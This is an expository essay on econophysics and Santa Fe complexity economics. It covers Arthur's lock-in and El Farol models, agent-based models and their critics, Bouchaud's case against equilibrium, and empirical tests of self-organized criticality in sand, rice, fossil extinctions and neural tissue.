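In *The interdisciplinarity of economics*, Truc, Santerre and colleagues (2023) disputed the milder reading. They followed citations from the 1950s onwards in 6,699 social science and humanities journals, 384 of them in economics, according to their technical appendix. They found that economics had historically been uniquely insular. It opened quickly after the 1990s, mostly to management and environmental science, but economics and management were still the least outward-looking of these disciplines. The disagreement over psychology may come from what each study counts as an outside citation. Psychologists cite a lot of medicine and neuroscience, so psychology looks open in general but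 not towards the other social sciences.

Truc and colleagues also found that the most influential economics journals had contributed little to the opening, unlike their counterparts in the other major social sciences. This is consistent with where econophysics was published. Respectable specialist journals accepted it, including *Quantitative Finance* and the *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control*, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a paper whose first author was an economist.

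The leading economics journals are unusually self-contained. Aistleitner and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2013, the top five drew 27.5 per cent of their citations from themselves or one another. The averages for sociology, political science and psychology were between 7.9 and 12.4 per cent. Physics, the field the econophysicists came from, is also rather inward-looking. The figure was 20.3 per cent for five general physics journals and 27.3 per cent for the specialised *Physical Review* journals, A to E. Since economics covers a wide range of subjects, one might expect its leading journals to have a lower figure than these specialised ones.

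Mainstream economists evidently overlook heterodox economists as well as physicists, even though heterodox economists have economics degrees and work in the discipline. They differ in rejecting the mainstream's main assumptions. Aistleitner and colleagues also report that less than 3 per cent of the citations in thirteen highly ranked mainstream journals went to thirteen heterodox journals. The share of citations in the heterodox journals that went to the mainstream ones fell from 47.6 per cent before the financial crisis to 24.6 per cent after it, partly because heterodox authors tend to cite older mainstream papers.

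Still, general insularity can't be the whole explanation, because economics was becoming more open just as econophysics arrived. It was also becoming more empirical. Angrist and colleagues found that the share of top-journal citations going to empirical papers had risen by about 20 percentage points since 1990. This should have helped econophysicists, who prided themselves on starting from data. But the empirical work that economists had come to admire used randomised trials and natural experiments to identify causes, and even a very precise estimate of a tail exponent doesn't identify a cause.

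Psychologists did much better in the same period. Truc (2025), in *The Disciplinary Mobility of Core Behavioral Economists*, found that psychologists in behavioural economics, which studies how people's actual decisions depart from the standard economic model, moved towards the core of economics, while some economists in the field moved away from it. Like the econophysicists, these psychologists were telling economists that a central assumption was wrong. But unlike most econophysicists, they wrote about individual choice, which economists already regarded as their subject.

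## Santa Fe economics and agent-based models

Econophysicists mostly worked on economics without economists, but the Santa Fe Institute involved some of the most eminent economists alive from the start. For its first economics workshop, the physicist Philip Anderson recruited the natural scientists and Kenneth Arrow recruited the economists. Both had won Nobel prizes, and Arrow had done as much as anyone to build the theory that the newcomers wanted to question. If econophysicists failed to win acceptance mainly because economists didn't know them or didn't listen, the Santa Fe group should have done better.

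### Ten days in 1987

The workshop ran from 8 to 18 September 1987. Arrow's team included Thomas Sargent, Lawrence Summers and José Scheinkman. Anderson's included Farmer, the computer scientist John Holland and the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Fontana counts only one economist from outside the mainstream, W. Brian Arthur of Stanford.

The economists and scientists found each other's habits strange. Arthur (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow and nonequilibrium economics*, recalls that the scientists asked why economists clung to perfect rationality and assumed so much linearity (where doubling a cause doubles its effect). Anderson responded to the economists' account of the world with "And you guys really believe that?" Another scientist objected that a model with a fixed list of variables can't represent novelty, such as a product nobody has invented yet. Arrow asked how physicists could call a problem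 solved when the system had not settled into a steady state. The problem concerned spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions.

Arthur thinks the physicists left with more respect for the difficulty of economics. An ion in a crystal responds to its neighbours, but a person responds to what she thinks other people will do, and they are guessing about her too. Arrow was less enthusiastic, telling Fontana in a 2009 interview that the two groups had never really come together.

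The meeting still went well enough for the institute to start a research programme in August 1988, with Arthur in charge. When he asked for guidance, John Reed of Citicorp, who was funding the work, sent word that the group could do as it liked provided the research dealt with the foundations of economics and was not conventional. Arthur's group decided to study economies out of equilibrium, although Arrow had hoped it would supplement the existing theory. By a second workshop in 1996, its members were treating standard equilibrium as a special case of their own approach.

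The programme turned back towards the mainstream under the economists Lawrence Blume and Steven Durlauf, who co-directed it from 1995 to 1998, although Durlauf also co-edited the rebellious volume from the 1996 workshop. Their own volume, from a third workshop in 2001, said that its models "do not represent any sort of rejection of neoclassical economics", and that economic theory had absorbed Santa Fe's advances without changing its fundamental nature. Fontana disagrees with that last claim, and attributes the change of tone mainly to a change in the programme's leaders and their aims. A later director, Samuel Bowles, replaced the programme with one in behavioural sciences.

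### Increasing returns

Arthur's best-known work, on increasing returns, predates the institute. Increasing returns occur when a product becomes cheaper or more useful as more people make or use it. Economic theory usually assumed diminishing returns, partly because they tend to give a single equilibrium. Increasing returns can give several, and economists had no general way to tell which one a market would reach. Arthur argued that small chance events can decide the outcome.

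Suppose two versions of a new technology, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half the customers prefer A and half prefer B, and each values their favourite at 11 points more than the other. Each purchase also adds 2 points to the value of the version bought, because its makers gain experience. Once A is six customers ahead, its lead is worth 12 points, so every later customer chooses A, even those who prefer B. B wins in the same way if it gets six ahead first.

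Until then, the lead moves up or down by one at random, as if someone were tossing a coin. The chance that A wins from a lead of $x$ customers is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{x+6}{12}$$

which is a case of the gambler's ruin formula that *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to this problem. From a level start, each version has an even chance, and on average the market locks in after 36 customers. If A begins with three extra customers, its chance rises to 75 per cent.

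The better version can lose. If each customer who chooses B adds 3 points to it, and each who chooses A adds only 2, B would be far superior with thousands of users. But there is a 1 in 64 chance that the first six customers all prefer A, and the seventh will then choose A whatever she prefers. Arthur (1989) concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such an outcome.

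It is less clear whether this has happened with important technologies. The usual example, which the economic historian Paul David made famous in 1985, is the QWERTY keyboard. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for a better rival keyboard was weak. The model shows that a market can lock in to an inferior technology, but not how often this happens in real markets.

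Arthur wrote the paper in 1983 and needed six years to publish it. In *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) says he tried the *American Economic Review* twice, under different editors, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in between. The *Economic Journal* finally accepted the paper after a second appeal. He had kept the mathematics simple so that undergraduates could follow it, and later considered this a crucial mistake. The paper was not technically impressive, and it did not solve a problem economists already recognised. It has since received more than 13,000 citations, according to Page in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

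### The dispute over priority

Journalists turned this into a story about a lone thinker ignored by a closed-minded profession. In January 1998, after *The New Yorker* retold it, Krugman called it "pure fiction" in *The Legend of Arthur*. He pointed out that mainstream journals had published about 140 papers on increasing returns by 1987. Victor Norman, one of the supposedly baffled economists in the story, had a book in proof at the time with a chapter on the subject. Krugman's *An Increasing Returns Chronology* adds that an influential model by Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz appeared in 1977 and Krugman's own first paper on increasing returns in trade in 1979, the year Arthur began to think about the question.

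Krugman was right that increasing returns were neither new nor taboo, but Arthur had not hidden this. In his preface, written in 1993, Arthur credits Krugman, Elhanan Helpman and Paul Romer with other important approaches and mentions forerunners as far back as Adam Smith. In his foreword to Arthur's book, Kenneth J. Arrow (1994) identifies its focus on change over time and on the lasting effects of random events as distinctive. Even this focus had precedents. Krugman found the models similar to Thomas Schelling's from the 1970s, and three American probability theorists had published a simpler version of Arthur's main theorems in 1980.

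Krugman's work on increasing returns succeeded much faster than Arthur's because it helped to explain something that already puzzled trade economists, which was why countries such as France and Germany sell each other the same kinds of goods. Arthur offered a general view of how history shapes markets, with several possible outcomes and no prediction of which would occur, so economists had less immediate use for it.

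Arthur wasn't much of an outsider either. Collins (2022), in *The outsider to the narrow-minded profession*, points out that Arthur had received an endowed chair at Stanford at 37, though for other work. If even he needed six years to get one paper into a leading journal, the rejection of physicists' papers is weak evidence of prejudice against physicists.

### El Farol and the minority game

Krugman had chaired the session at the American Economic Association's 1994 meeting where Arthur presented his next well-known model. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) starts from El Farol, a real bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. In the model, 100 people decide independently each week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so a person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and otherwise stays home. She knows only how many people came in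 past weeks.

No forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If all 100 people expect an empty bar, all of them go. Arthur therefore gave each simulated person a random handful of simple forecasting rules from a large collection. If the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, typical rules would predict:

- the same as last week, 35
- the mirror image of last week around 50, which is 65
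- the same as two weeks ago, 22
- the same as five weeks ago, 76

Each person follows whichever of her rules has been most accurate so far. After every Thursday she updates their records, and may switch.

Attendance fluctuated, but its average always settled at 60. If 70 people followed rules that predicted a crowd, only 30 would go. Rules that predicted low numbers would then gain credibility, and more people would go. Regular cycles disappeared because anyone who noticed that the bar filled up every third week would avoid it that week. The rules in use changed constantly, but on average 40 per cent predicted more than 60 people and 60 per cent predicted fewer.

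Arthur presented this as a problem that deductive logic cannot solve, but game theory has a standard solution in which people choose at random. If each person goes with a probability of about 0.6, attendance averages about 60 with a typical deviation of 5, and nobody can gain by behaving differently. Arthur knew of this solution but objected that it doesn't explain how people with simple rules reach it. Zambrano later proved that Arthur's learning process leads to attendance like that in the game's equilibria. The model still supports Arthur's view that economists should study how people learn.

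In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the El Farol bar problem into the minority game. An odd number $N$ of players each choose 0 or 1, and those on the less popular side win. Players remember which side won in each of the last $m$ rounds. Each player has a few fixed look-up tables, usually two, that give a choice for every possible history. In each round, the player uses the table that would have won most often so far.

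With a memory of two rounds, there are four possible histories (00, 01, 10 and 11) and therefore $2^4 = 16$ tables. If 101 players have two tables each, there are about 13 copies of every table. When a table does well, its owners all follow it and end up in the majority. The two sides are then much less equal than if everyone tossed a coin. With a very long memory, the players' tables have little in common, and the results look like coin tossing. With a memory of intermediate length, the players do better than chance, although none of them intends to coordinate.

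Simulations by Robert Savit and colleagues showed that what matters is the ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{2^m}{N}$$

Challet, Matteo Marsili and Riccardo Zecchina then used the mathematics of spin glasses to calculate a critical value of $\alpha$, about 0.34, for players with two tables. Past results still contain some information about which side will win next when $\alpha$ is above this value, but below it the players have used up that information, as traders are supposed to do in an efficient market. With 101 players and a memory of five rounds, $\alpha$ is $32/101 \approx 0.32$, close to the value at which the players coordinate best.

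Shalizi objected that people in experiments don't choose in this way. He also suggests in *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* that much of the look-up tables' appeal was that physicists could analyse them with techniques they already had. He admired some of the mathematics, but not the claims that it applied to financial markets and traffic. His objection about how people choose has less force against Arthur's main result, because average attendance stayed at 60 with many different sets of rules. It is much stronger against the critical value of 0.34, which depends on players having a small number of fixed tables, since nobody had shown that real traders have anything like a value of $m$.

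### A stock market inside a computer

The Santa Fe programme's most ambitious early project was an artificial stock market, which Arthur, Holland, the economist Blake LeBaron and the physicist Richard Palmer developed with Paul Tayler. It was one of the first agent-based models in economics, which simulate many individually specified actors that interact and follow rules. Arthur remembers Arrow staring at its moving price chart for a long time without saying much.

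The market has one share, whose dividend fluctuates, and a safe asset that pays fixed interest. In the standard version, 25 traders have 100 forecasting rules each. A rule has two parts: a condition that says when to use it, and a forecast of the form

$$\text{expected } (p_{t+1} + d_{t+1}) = a\,(p_t + d_t) + b$$

where $p$ is the price, $d$ the dividend, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers that differ between rules. For example, one rule might apply only when the price is above its recent average, with $a = 1.02$ and $b = 0$. If the price is 80 and the dividend 10, a trader using it expects a total of 91.8 next period. Traders who expect more buy more shares, and the computer finds the price at which purchases equal sales.

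A condition is a row of about a dozen positions, each describing one feature of the market. A position can require the feature to be present or absent, or it can be blank, which means the feature doesn't matter. Some features compare the price with the dividend, as an investor interested in fundamentals would, and others compare the price only with past prices, as chart-watchers do.

From time to time each trader discards the worst rules and creates new ones with Holland's genetic algorithm, which copies successful rules, combines parts of them and randomly mutates them. When traders did this about every 1,000 periods, the price stayed close to the level that rational expectations would give, trading was light, and few conditions based on past prices survived in their rules. When they did it about every 250 periods, they traded more and relied more on past prices. Bubbles and crashes appeared,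 and returns had fat tails and clustered volatility, as in real markets.

The designers thought that fast learners create patterns for one another to exploit. If enough traders expect rises to continue, their buying raises the price and confirms the forecast. Arthur (2014) still described the model's alternation of calm and turbulent periods as exactly like the real stock market.

Norman Ehrentreich, whose book on the model appeared in 2008, found a flaw in the mutation rule. Mutation filled a blank position with the same probability that it blanked a filled one. Useful conditions were rare, so most positions were blank. If ten of the twelve are blank, a mutation is five times as likely to add a condition as to remove one. Mutation therefore kept adding conditions whether or not they helped, and it did so more often when learning was fast.

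After Ehrentreich corrected this, traders learned to leave their conditions blank at either learning speed. An error in the program had produced much of the apparent technical trading. Prices still behaved differently under fast and slow learning, but the correction undermined the explanation. The error had remained in one of the field's most famous models for years.

### Economists' objections

Ehrentreich's discovery illustrates the most common objection to agent-based models, that modellers have too much freedom in choosing the agents' rules. Perfect rationality determines what a person will do, at least once a modeller has specified her aims and information, but she can fall short of it in countless ways. A modeller who tries enough of them will probably find one that produces fat tails. As in Durlauf's criticism of complexity research, the modeller may then be unable to use the data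 to distinguish that mechanism from its rivals.

Agent-based models are also hard to estimate. Economists can often write down a formula for how likely their data are under a given equation, but they usually have to run an agent-based model to find out what it implies. Trying ten values for each of ten parameters would require $10^{10}$ runs, which would take over 300 years at one second per run.

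The third objection comes from Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose firms hire more workers whenever prices rise unexpectedly. A government that notices this might try to reduce unemployment by keeping inflation permanently high. But firms will come to expect the higher inflation and stop responding to it. A simulation in which firms always follow the old hiring rule would wrongly predict that the policy works.

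Economists had already used this argument against other economists. In the 1960s and 1970s, some of them modelled economies in which prices don't balance supply and demand, so people can't sell all the labour or goods they want to. Bouchaud (2026) writes in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* that the profession abandoned this work without refuting it empirically. The models were too hard to solve with more than two markets, and after Lucas, economists wanted every rule of behaviour to follow from optimisation.

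Agent-based modellers have reasonable replies. They can take many of the rules from surveys and laboratory experiments, as the economist Cars Hommes has done by asking people to forecast prices in artificial markets. Taking rules from such evidence also partly answers Shalizi. Modellers can search possible parameter values more efficiently than by trying every combination, and can set some numbers directly from records of households and firms. In reply to Lucas, they can point out that agents need not have fixed rules, since the traders in the artificial stock market change theirs all the time.

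These replies are stronger for some models than for others. Many large agent-based models of whole economies do use fixed rules of thumb, and Lucas's criticism still applies to them whenever a policy would give people a reason to change those rules. Letting agents learn reduces the problem but brings back the free choices, since the modeler has to decide how they learn.

### After the 2008 crisis

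Arthur writes that the mainstream "didn't exactly throw open its doors" until the financial crisis. At the time, central banks relied mainly on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms make optimal plans and outside shocks disturb the economy. Many of these models had a single representative household and no banks that could fail. Jean-Claude Trichet, president of the European Central Bank, said in 2010 that policymakers had "felt abandoned by conventional tools", and suggested agent-based modelling as one approach to explore.

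Some central banks took up agent-based models. In 2016 the Bank of England published one of the British housing market, with Farmer among its authors. It simulates individual renters, owners and landlords, and the researchers used it to study a limit on mortgages that are large relative to the borrower's income. In the model, the limit dampened the cycle in house prices. In 2022 the Bank of Canada published an agent-based model of the whole Canadian economy. Central banks kept their DSGE models, however, and mostly used the new ones alongside them.

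The Canadian model builds on a model of Austria that Sebastian Poledna, Michael Miess, Hommes and Katrin Rabitsch described in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (*European Economic Review*, 2023). The Austrian model represents the country with millions of agents and bases their incomes, jobs and purchases on national accounts and other official statistics. The researchers compared its forecasts, from one quarter to three years ahead, with those of a DSGE model and standard statistical models. They described it as the first agent-based model able to compete with these models in forecasting data not used to build it.

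This forecasting performance answers the complaint that agent-based models can be made to explain anything but can't predict. But part of the performance may come from the agents' own forecasts of growth and inflation, which use simple statistical rules similar to those in the rival models. Matching the benchmarks in ordinary years also doesn't show that the model would do better in a crisis, which was the reason for wanting a new type of model. The model can, however, forecast individual industries, which most standard models can't.

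The pandemic tested a related model, in which industries run short of workers, customers and supplies. In May 2020 Anton Pichler, Farmer and three colleagues forecast that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate was later 22.1 per cent. One close forecast could be luck, but the researchers published it in advance, and the model also predicted which industries would suffer.

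Economics journals have also become more open to agent-based modelling. In 2025 the *Journal of Economic Literature*, which publishes surveys for economists in general, printed a 91-page review of the method by Farmer and Robert Axtell, one of its pioneers. They credit it with improving the understanding of clustered volatility, price impact, housing markets and risks to the financial system, and discuss the obstacles that remain. The review's publication shows that editors now consider the method worth explaining to the profession, but it is weaker evidence that most economists use it.

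Meanwhile, mainstream economists developed their own alternatives to the representative household. The best-known is HANK (heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian), a family of models with many households that differ in income and savings. In 2018 Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante used one to study a cut in interest rates. In the older models, households spend more after a cut mainly because saving earns less. In HANK, many households have little money to spare, and most of the extra spending comes from higher wages and employment as the economy picks up.

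HANK models removed a large part of what outsiders had found absurd about macroeconomics, but they did not come from Santa Fe. Economists had been building models with many unequal households since well before the crisis, including a famous 1998 model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith. Households in HANK models still plan optimally with correct expectations, and markets still reach equilibrium. Economists therefore accepted the criticism that people differ but mostly rejected the criticism that they don't optimise. That position may yet change. Bouchaud notes that Moll himself has recently pointed out that such models require intractable calculations from both the households in them and the economists who use them.

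### Bouchaud's case against equilibrium

Bouchaud's July 2026 review makes the broadest recent case for the Santa Fe group's original position. He accepts that economists can prove an equilibrium exists in many models, but asks whether an economy would reach it in a reasonable time. He points out that diamond ought to turn into graphite, but does so too slowly to matter in practice. He describes how an economy can instead get stuck in one of many possible states, fluctuate forever, or drift towards a fragile state in which small disturbances spread (a version of self-organized criticality).

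He illustrates the first with a restaurant that people like better when it is busy. Suppose the most that customers would pay to eat there alone is spread evenly between nothing and $10, and a full room adds $20 to each person's limit. At $15, a full restaurant stays full and an empty one stays empty. An owner with a full room can raise the price to $20 without losing anyone. At $21, the tenth of customers who care least for the food stop coming, which makes the place less attractive to others, and attendance falls to 90 per cent, then 70, then 30, then zero. Going back to $20 doesn't help, because the owner has to charge less than $10 before anyone will enter an empty room.

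For the second possibility, Bouchaud and colleagues took a standard model of firms that buy from one another and added rules for how firms adjust prices and production. The model has the same equilibrium whatever the rules. But depending on how strongly firms react and how quickly goods spoil, the economy can reach that equilibrium, collapse, or cycle indefinitely without any outside shock. The third possibility arises when firms save money by holding smaller stocks of parts. This is sensible for each firm, but the combined effect is to bring the whole supply chain closer to the point where one shortage causes many others.

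Some of this work has reached leading economics journals. In 2023, Bouchaud and the economist Roger Farmer published a model in the *Journal of Political Economy*, a collaboration between a physicist and an economist like the one behind Gabaix's work on price swings. In their model, people's beliefs affect the event they are trying to predict, as when pessimism about the economy reduces spending. The traders in the model never stop disagreeing, and some get very rich from bold bets that happen to succeed.

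Bouchaud acknowledges that there is at this stage "no smoking gun", by which he means no precise prediction from these models that data have clearly confirmed. He nevertheless puts the burden of proof on those who believe that millions of different, interacting people quickly settle into a unique and stable equilibrium.

This is a persuasive argument that economists should check how equilibrium comes about, which they often don't, but a less persuasive reason to believe in any of the alternatives. Models with many interacting parts may be unstable for most choices of their parameters, but the economy's parameters are not chosen at random. Firms that keep too little stock can go bankrupt, and governments regulate banks because of past crises. Bouchaud himself reports that the fragile state in the supply-chain model can disappear if firms have enough alternative suppliers. He also concedes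 later in the review that the burden of proof "cuts both ways empirically", though he thinks the equilibrium side has the harder case.

The rival explanations make different predictions. An economy that fluctuates chaotically, far from any critical point, need not produce power laws or long-lasting correlations, whereas one that drifts towards a critical point should. Bouchaud cites an estimate that each price rise by a firm directly causes about 0.9 further rises among its customers. One initial rise would then lead to ten in total, and if each rise caused one more, the total would have no limit. But the estimate comes from calibrating one model, and he admits that the field has "many more narratives than we have hard empirical evidence".

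## Self-organized criticality and the edge of chaos: claims and tests

The idea that an economy could drift into a fragile state by itself comes from a model of a sandpile. Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, published the model in 1987 and called the effect self-organized criticality. It raised hopes of applying the physics of critical points to systems such as ecosystems and stock markets. The obstacle had been that water reaches its critical point only if an experimenter sets the temperature and pressure precisely, and nobody does this for an ecosystem or a stock market.

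### The sandpile

The model is a square grid of cells, each holding some grains. A computer drops one grain on a random cell. Any cell with four or more grains topples and gives one grain to each of its four neighbours. Grains that go over the edge of the grid disappear. A toppling can bring a neighbour up to four grains, so that it topples too. The next grain falls only after all toppling has stopped. The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings that one grain sets off.

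Suppose a grain has just landed on the middle cell of this small grid, raising it from three to four:

$$\begin{matrix}1&3&2\\3&4&1\\2&2&3\end{matrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{matrix}1&4&2\\4&0&2\\2&3&3\end{matrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{matrix}3&0&3\\0&2&2\\3&3&3\end{matrix}$$

The middle cell topples and brings two of its neighbours to four grains. Those two topple, each losing one grain over the edge, and the avalanche ends after three topplings. If the grain had landed in the top left corner, no cell would have toppled. But if every cell had held three grains, a grain in the middle would have caused ten topplings and sent twelve grains over the edge.

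The pile moves towards an intermediate density whatever density it starts with. It fills up when it is sparse, because its avalanches are small and rarely reach the edge, and it empties when it is full, because large avalanches carry many grains away.

At that density, avalanches can't have a fixed typical size. In the long run, as many grains must leave as arrive. A grain in the middle can leave only if topplings move it from cell to cell in varying directions, and a random walk takes about $n^2$ steps to travel $n$ cells. On a grid ten times as wide, a grain therefore needs about a hundred times as many steps to get out, so the average avalanche must be about a hundred times larger, even though many new grains still cause no avalanche. In simulations, avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law up to a limit set by the size of the grid, though this argument doesn't prove that they must.

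*25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues, 2015), a review partly by physicists who work on the theory, points out that not every cell in such a pile is about to topple. Cells in a large grid hold an average of 17/8, or 2.125, grains. Physicists call the pile critical because a disturbance can spread over any distance, though it usually doesn't spread far.

The original model was also an awkward example of the theory, because physicists still could not agree on the exponents of its avalanches after decades of simulation. In a variant by S. S. Manna, a toppling cell sends its grains to randomly chosen neighbours. This model's exponents are reproducible and don't depend on the layout of the grid. Computer models therefore support the central claim well: a system can bring itself to a critical point. Some physicists objected that even these models involve hidden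 tuning, because someone has to hold back each new grain until the last avalanche has finished. That is a fair description of the models, but many natural processes do build up slowly and release quickly.

### What Bak claimed

Earthquakes were an obvious application because the earth's crust builds up stress over centuries and releases it in seconds. Seismologists had also known for decades that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Bak and Tang argued in 1989 that there was virtually no hope of specific predictions, because the size of an earthquake depends on minor details of the crust far from where it starts.

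Bak then extended the idea to evolution, with Kim Sneppen, and to economics, with a group that included José Scheinkman, one of the economists at the 1987 Santa Fe workshop. His 1996 book *How Nature Works* added the brain, among much else. The boldest published version was the entire abstract of a 1989 paper with Kan Chen: "Fractals in nature originate from self-organized critical dynamical processes". (A fractal is a shape or record that looks similar at different magnifications.)

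Watkins and colleagues distinguish the modest claim that some systems tune themselves to a critical point from the broader claims that self-organized criticality causes all fractals or all power laws. They consider both broader claims long refuted, and doubt that Bak made the claim about power laws. But they admit that readers could get that impression from his book, which discusses solar flares, where the theory might apply, alongside word frequencies, where it almost certainly doesn't.

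### Sand and rice

Sidney Nagel's group at the University of Chicago tried the experiment with real sand. In one version, they turned a drum very slowly so that the slope of the sand inside kept increasing, and detected the falling grains with a capacitor that could register a single one. Most avalanches swept across the whole pile and lasted about equally long, instead of occurring in all sizes.

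The reason is that sand has two characteristic slopes. A pile builds up to the steeper one, slides until it reaches the gentler one, and then builds up again. A slide that has started tends to continue because moving grains have momentum, which the sandpile model leaves out. Nagel's group concluded that real sand organizes itself but does not become critical. Another group, which dropped grains one at a time onto a pile on a scale, did see a wide range of avalanche sizes, but only when the base of the pile was less than about 30 grains in radius. Such a pile may be too small to have two distinct slopes.

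*Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (1996), by Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues, compared grains of different shapes. Piles of long grains showed self-organized critical behaviour, but piles of rounder ones did not. Long grains have more friction and more ways to lock together, which probably keeps momentum from building up.

*Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality* (2003) reported a later, stricter test on a three-dimensional rice pile. In a critical system, the size of the largest avalanches should grow as a fixed power of the system's width. The measured exponent was 1.99, so doubling the width allows avalanches about four times as large. This is much better evidence than a straight line on one plot, because the same two exponents must describe piles of every width.

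Bak and his co-authors had argued that the critical state was robust and needed no fine adjustment, so the shape of a grain should not have mattered. Defenders can reasonably say that the sandpile was only an illustration and that the first papers also discussed coupled pendulums, but Frette and colleagues concluded that self-organized criticality is less universal than physicists had first supposed, and that it depends on how the system loses energy.

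### Extinctions

Bak and Sneppen's model of evolution is a ring of species, each with a random fitness between 0 and 1. At every step the least fit species dies out and a new one with random fitness replaces it. The two neighbouring species also get new random fitnesses, because their environment has changed. Eventually nearly all the fitnesses lie above about 0.67, and replacements come in bursts of all sizes. If real evolution works like this, mass extinctions can happen without an outside cause such as an asteroid impact.

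In 1997 Ricard Solé, Bak and two colleagues reported fossil evidence in *Nature*. They computed the power spectrum of extinctions, which shows how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency, over roughly 550 million years. They found a $1/f$ spectrum, in which fluctuations at a tenth of the frequency have ten times the power. This suggested that extinctions hundreds of millions of years apart were somehow connected.

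Geologists divide the fossil record into stages of unequal length, each lasting several million years. The method needed evenly spaced data, so Solé's team drew straight lines between the stages and read off a value for every million years. Suppose 10 families died out in one stage and 50 in the next, five million years later. The line between them adds values of 18, 26, 34 and 42, which are close to their neighbours only because they lie on that line.

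In 1998, also in *Nature*, James Kirchner and Anne Weil showed that this procedure gives a $1/f$ spectrum even for simulated extinctions with no connection between them. Solé confirmed the problem independently. A separate analysis, *Originations and Extinctions*, found that shuffling the interpolated data hardly changed the spectrum, while the raw data gave a flat one.

In *Power spectra of extinction in the fossil record*, Newman and Eble (1998) computed the spectrum more directly. The fast fluctuations reflected only the lengths of the stages and the method of filling the gaps. The slow ones fitted an exponential curve, with correlations that faded over about 40 million years. An average family of marine animals lasts 58.5 million years in one of their two databases, so it isn't surprising that extinctions 40 million years apart are correlated. A power law fitted the slow fluctuations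 about equally well, so Newman and Eble did not rule it out, but they showed that nothing in the data favoured it.

The sizes of extinctions also roughly follow a power law, but a smooth decline in extinction rates can explain this without any avalanches. According to *Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record*, extinction rates have fallen approximately as one over time. Suppose that the rate is $1{,}000/t$ after $t$ million years. It stays above 100 for the first 10 million years and above 10 for the first 100 million. A threshold ten times lower is therefore exceeded for ten times as long, which is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.

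Mark Newman, who later surveyed such theories with Richard Palmer in *Models of Extinction*, also built a model in which species don't affect one another. Occasional external shocks, such as changes in climate, kill every species that can't tolerate the stress, and new species replace them. The sizes of the resulting extinctions also follow a power law. *Statistics of Certain Models of Evolution* replied that Newman's model was still an example of self-organized criticality, because it balances two opposing processes as the sandpile does. That may be right by definition, but if the term covers both extinctions that spread from species to species and extinctions caused by external shocks, calling extinctions self-organized critical doesn't tell a palaeontologist what caused them.

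### Why a power law proves so little

Self-organized criticality produces power laws, but so do many simpler processes. Imagine colonies of bacteria that double every hour, while a disinfectant permanently stops half of the remaining colonies each hour. Half of all colonies get past the first doubling, a quarter past the second and an eighth past the third. Doubling the size therefore halves the number of colonies that reach it, so the tail exponent is 1. In general, if colonies grow at rate $g$ and stop at random at rate $k$, the share that grows for longer than $t$ is $e^{-kt}$. A colony that starts at size 1 has size $x = e^{gt}$ by then, which gives

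$$P(\text{size} > x) = e^{-kt} = x^{-k/g}$$

The colonies never interact, and nothing in the process is near a critical point.

Another example is a running total of coin tosses that starts at zero, goes up by one for each head and goes down by one for each tail. The chance that the total has not yet returned to zero is about 8 per cent after 100 tosses and 0.8 per cent after 10,000. This chance falls as one over the square root of the number of tosses, even though every toss is independent.

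A system can also pass near a critical point without settling there. In 2006 Ole Peters and David Neelin studied rain over tropical oceans as such a system. Rainfall increases sharply above a certain level of water vapour in the air, and it varies most around that level, much as a magnet fluctuates most at its critical temperature. Evaporation raises the water vapour above this level and showers bring it back below, so it stays near the level much of the time but varies over a range. Watkins and colleagues suggest that some systems described as self-organized critical may instead behave this way.

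Sometimes a power law comes from outside the system being studied. The aurora has bursts of many sizes, but the solar wind that supplies its energy is turbulent and has a similar pattern, so researchers have struggled to determine how much of the aurora's pattern arises near the Earth.

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld were originally interested in correlations, or how strongly events at one place and time are related to events at other places and times. Correlations are hard to measure, so researchers measured the sizes of avalanches as a substitute. Watkins and colleagues argue that many researchers gradually forgot it was a substitute. Some variants of the sandpile model have power-law avalanches but no correlations in space.

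Solar flares show why it helps to test a model against a second measurement. Their energies follow a power law over more than eight orders of magnitude, and a 1991 model based on the sandpile reproduced this distribution. The model also implied that flares occur at random, independent times. One later study of X-ray data contradicted this by finding that the waiting times between flares followed a power law, although other data had seemed to support the model. Solar flares remain, along with earthquakes, among the better candidates for self-organized criticality, but their sizes were easier to match than their timing. Better methods of fitting power laws, like those Clauset and colleagues developed, can establish that a power law is present but not what produced it.

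### Neuronal avalanches

Most of the notable evidence since the review concerns the brain. This research began in 2003, when John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz placed tissue from the cortex of rats on an 8 × 8 grid of electrodes and recorded when each electrode picked up activity. *Criticality, Connectivity, and Neural Disorder*, a 2021 review, explains that researchers divide such a recording into short time steps and call an unbroken run of active steps, with silence before and after, one avalanche.

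The sizes of the avalanches followed a power law, and each active electrode was followed on average by about one more. Activity would die out quickly if that average were well below one, and would spread through the whole network if it were above one. But the tissue was very different from a working brain. According to *Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, the cultured tissue was active by itself, while fresh slices were silent until the experimenters stimulated them with drugs.

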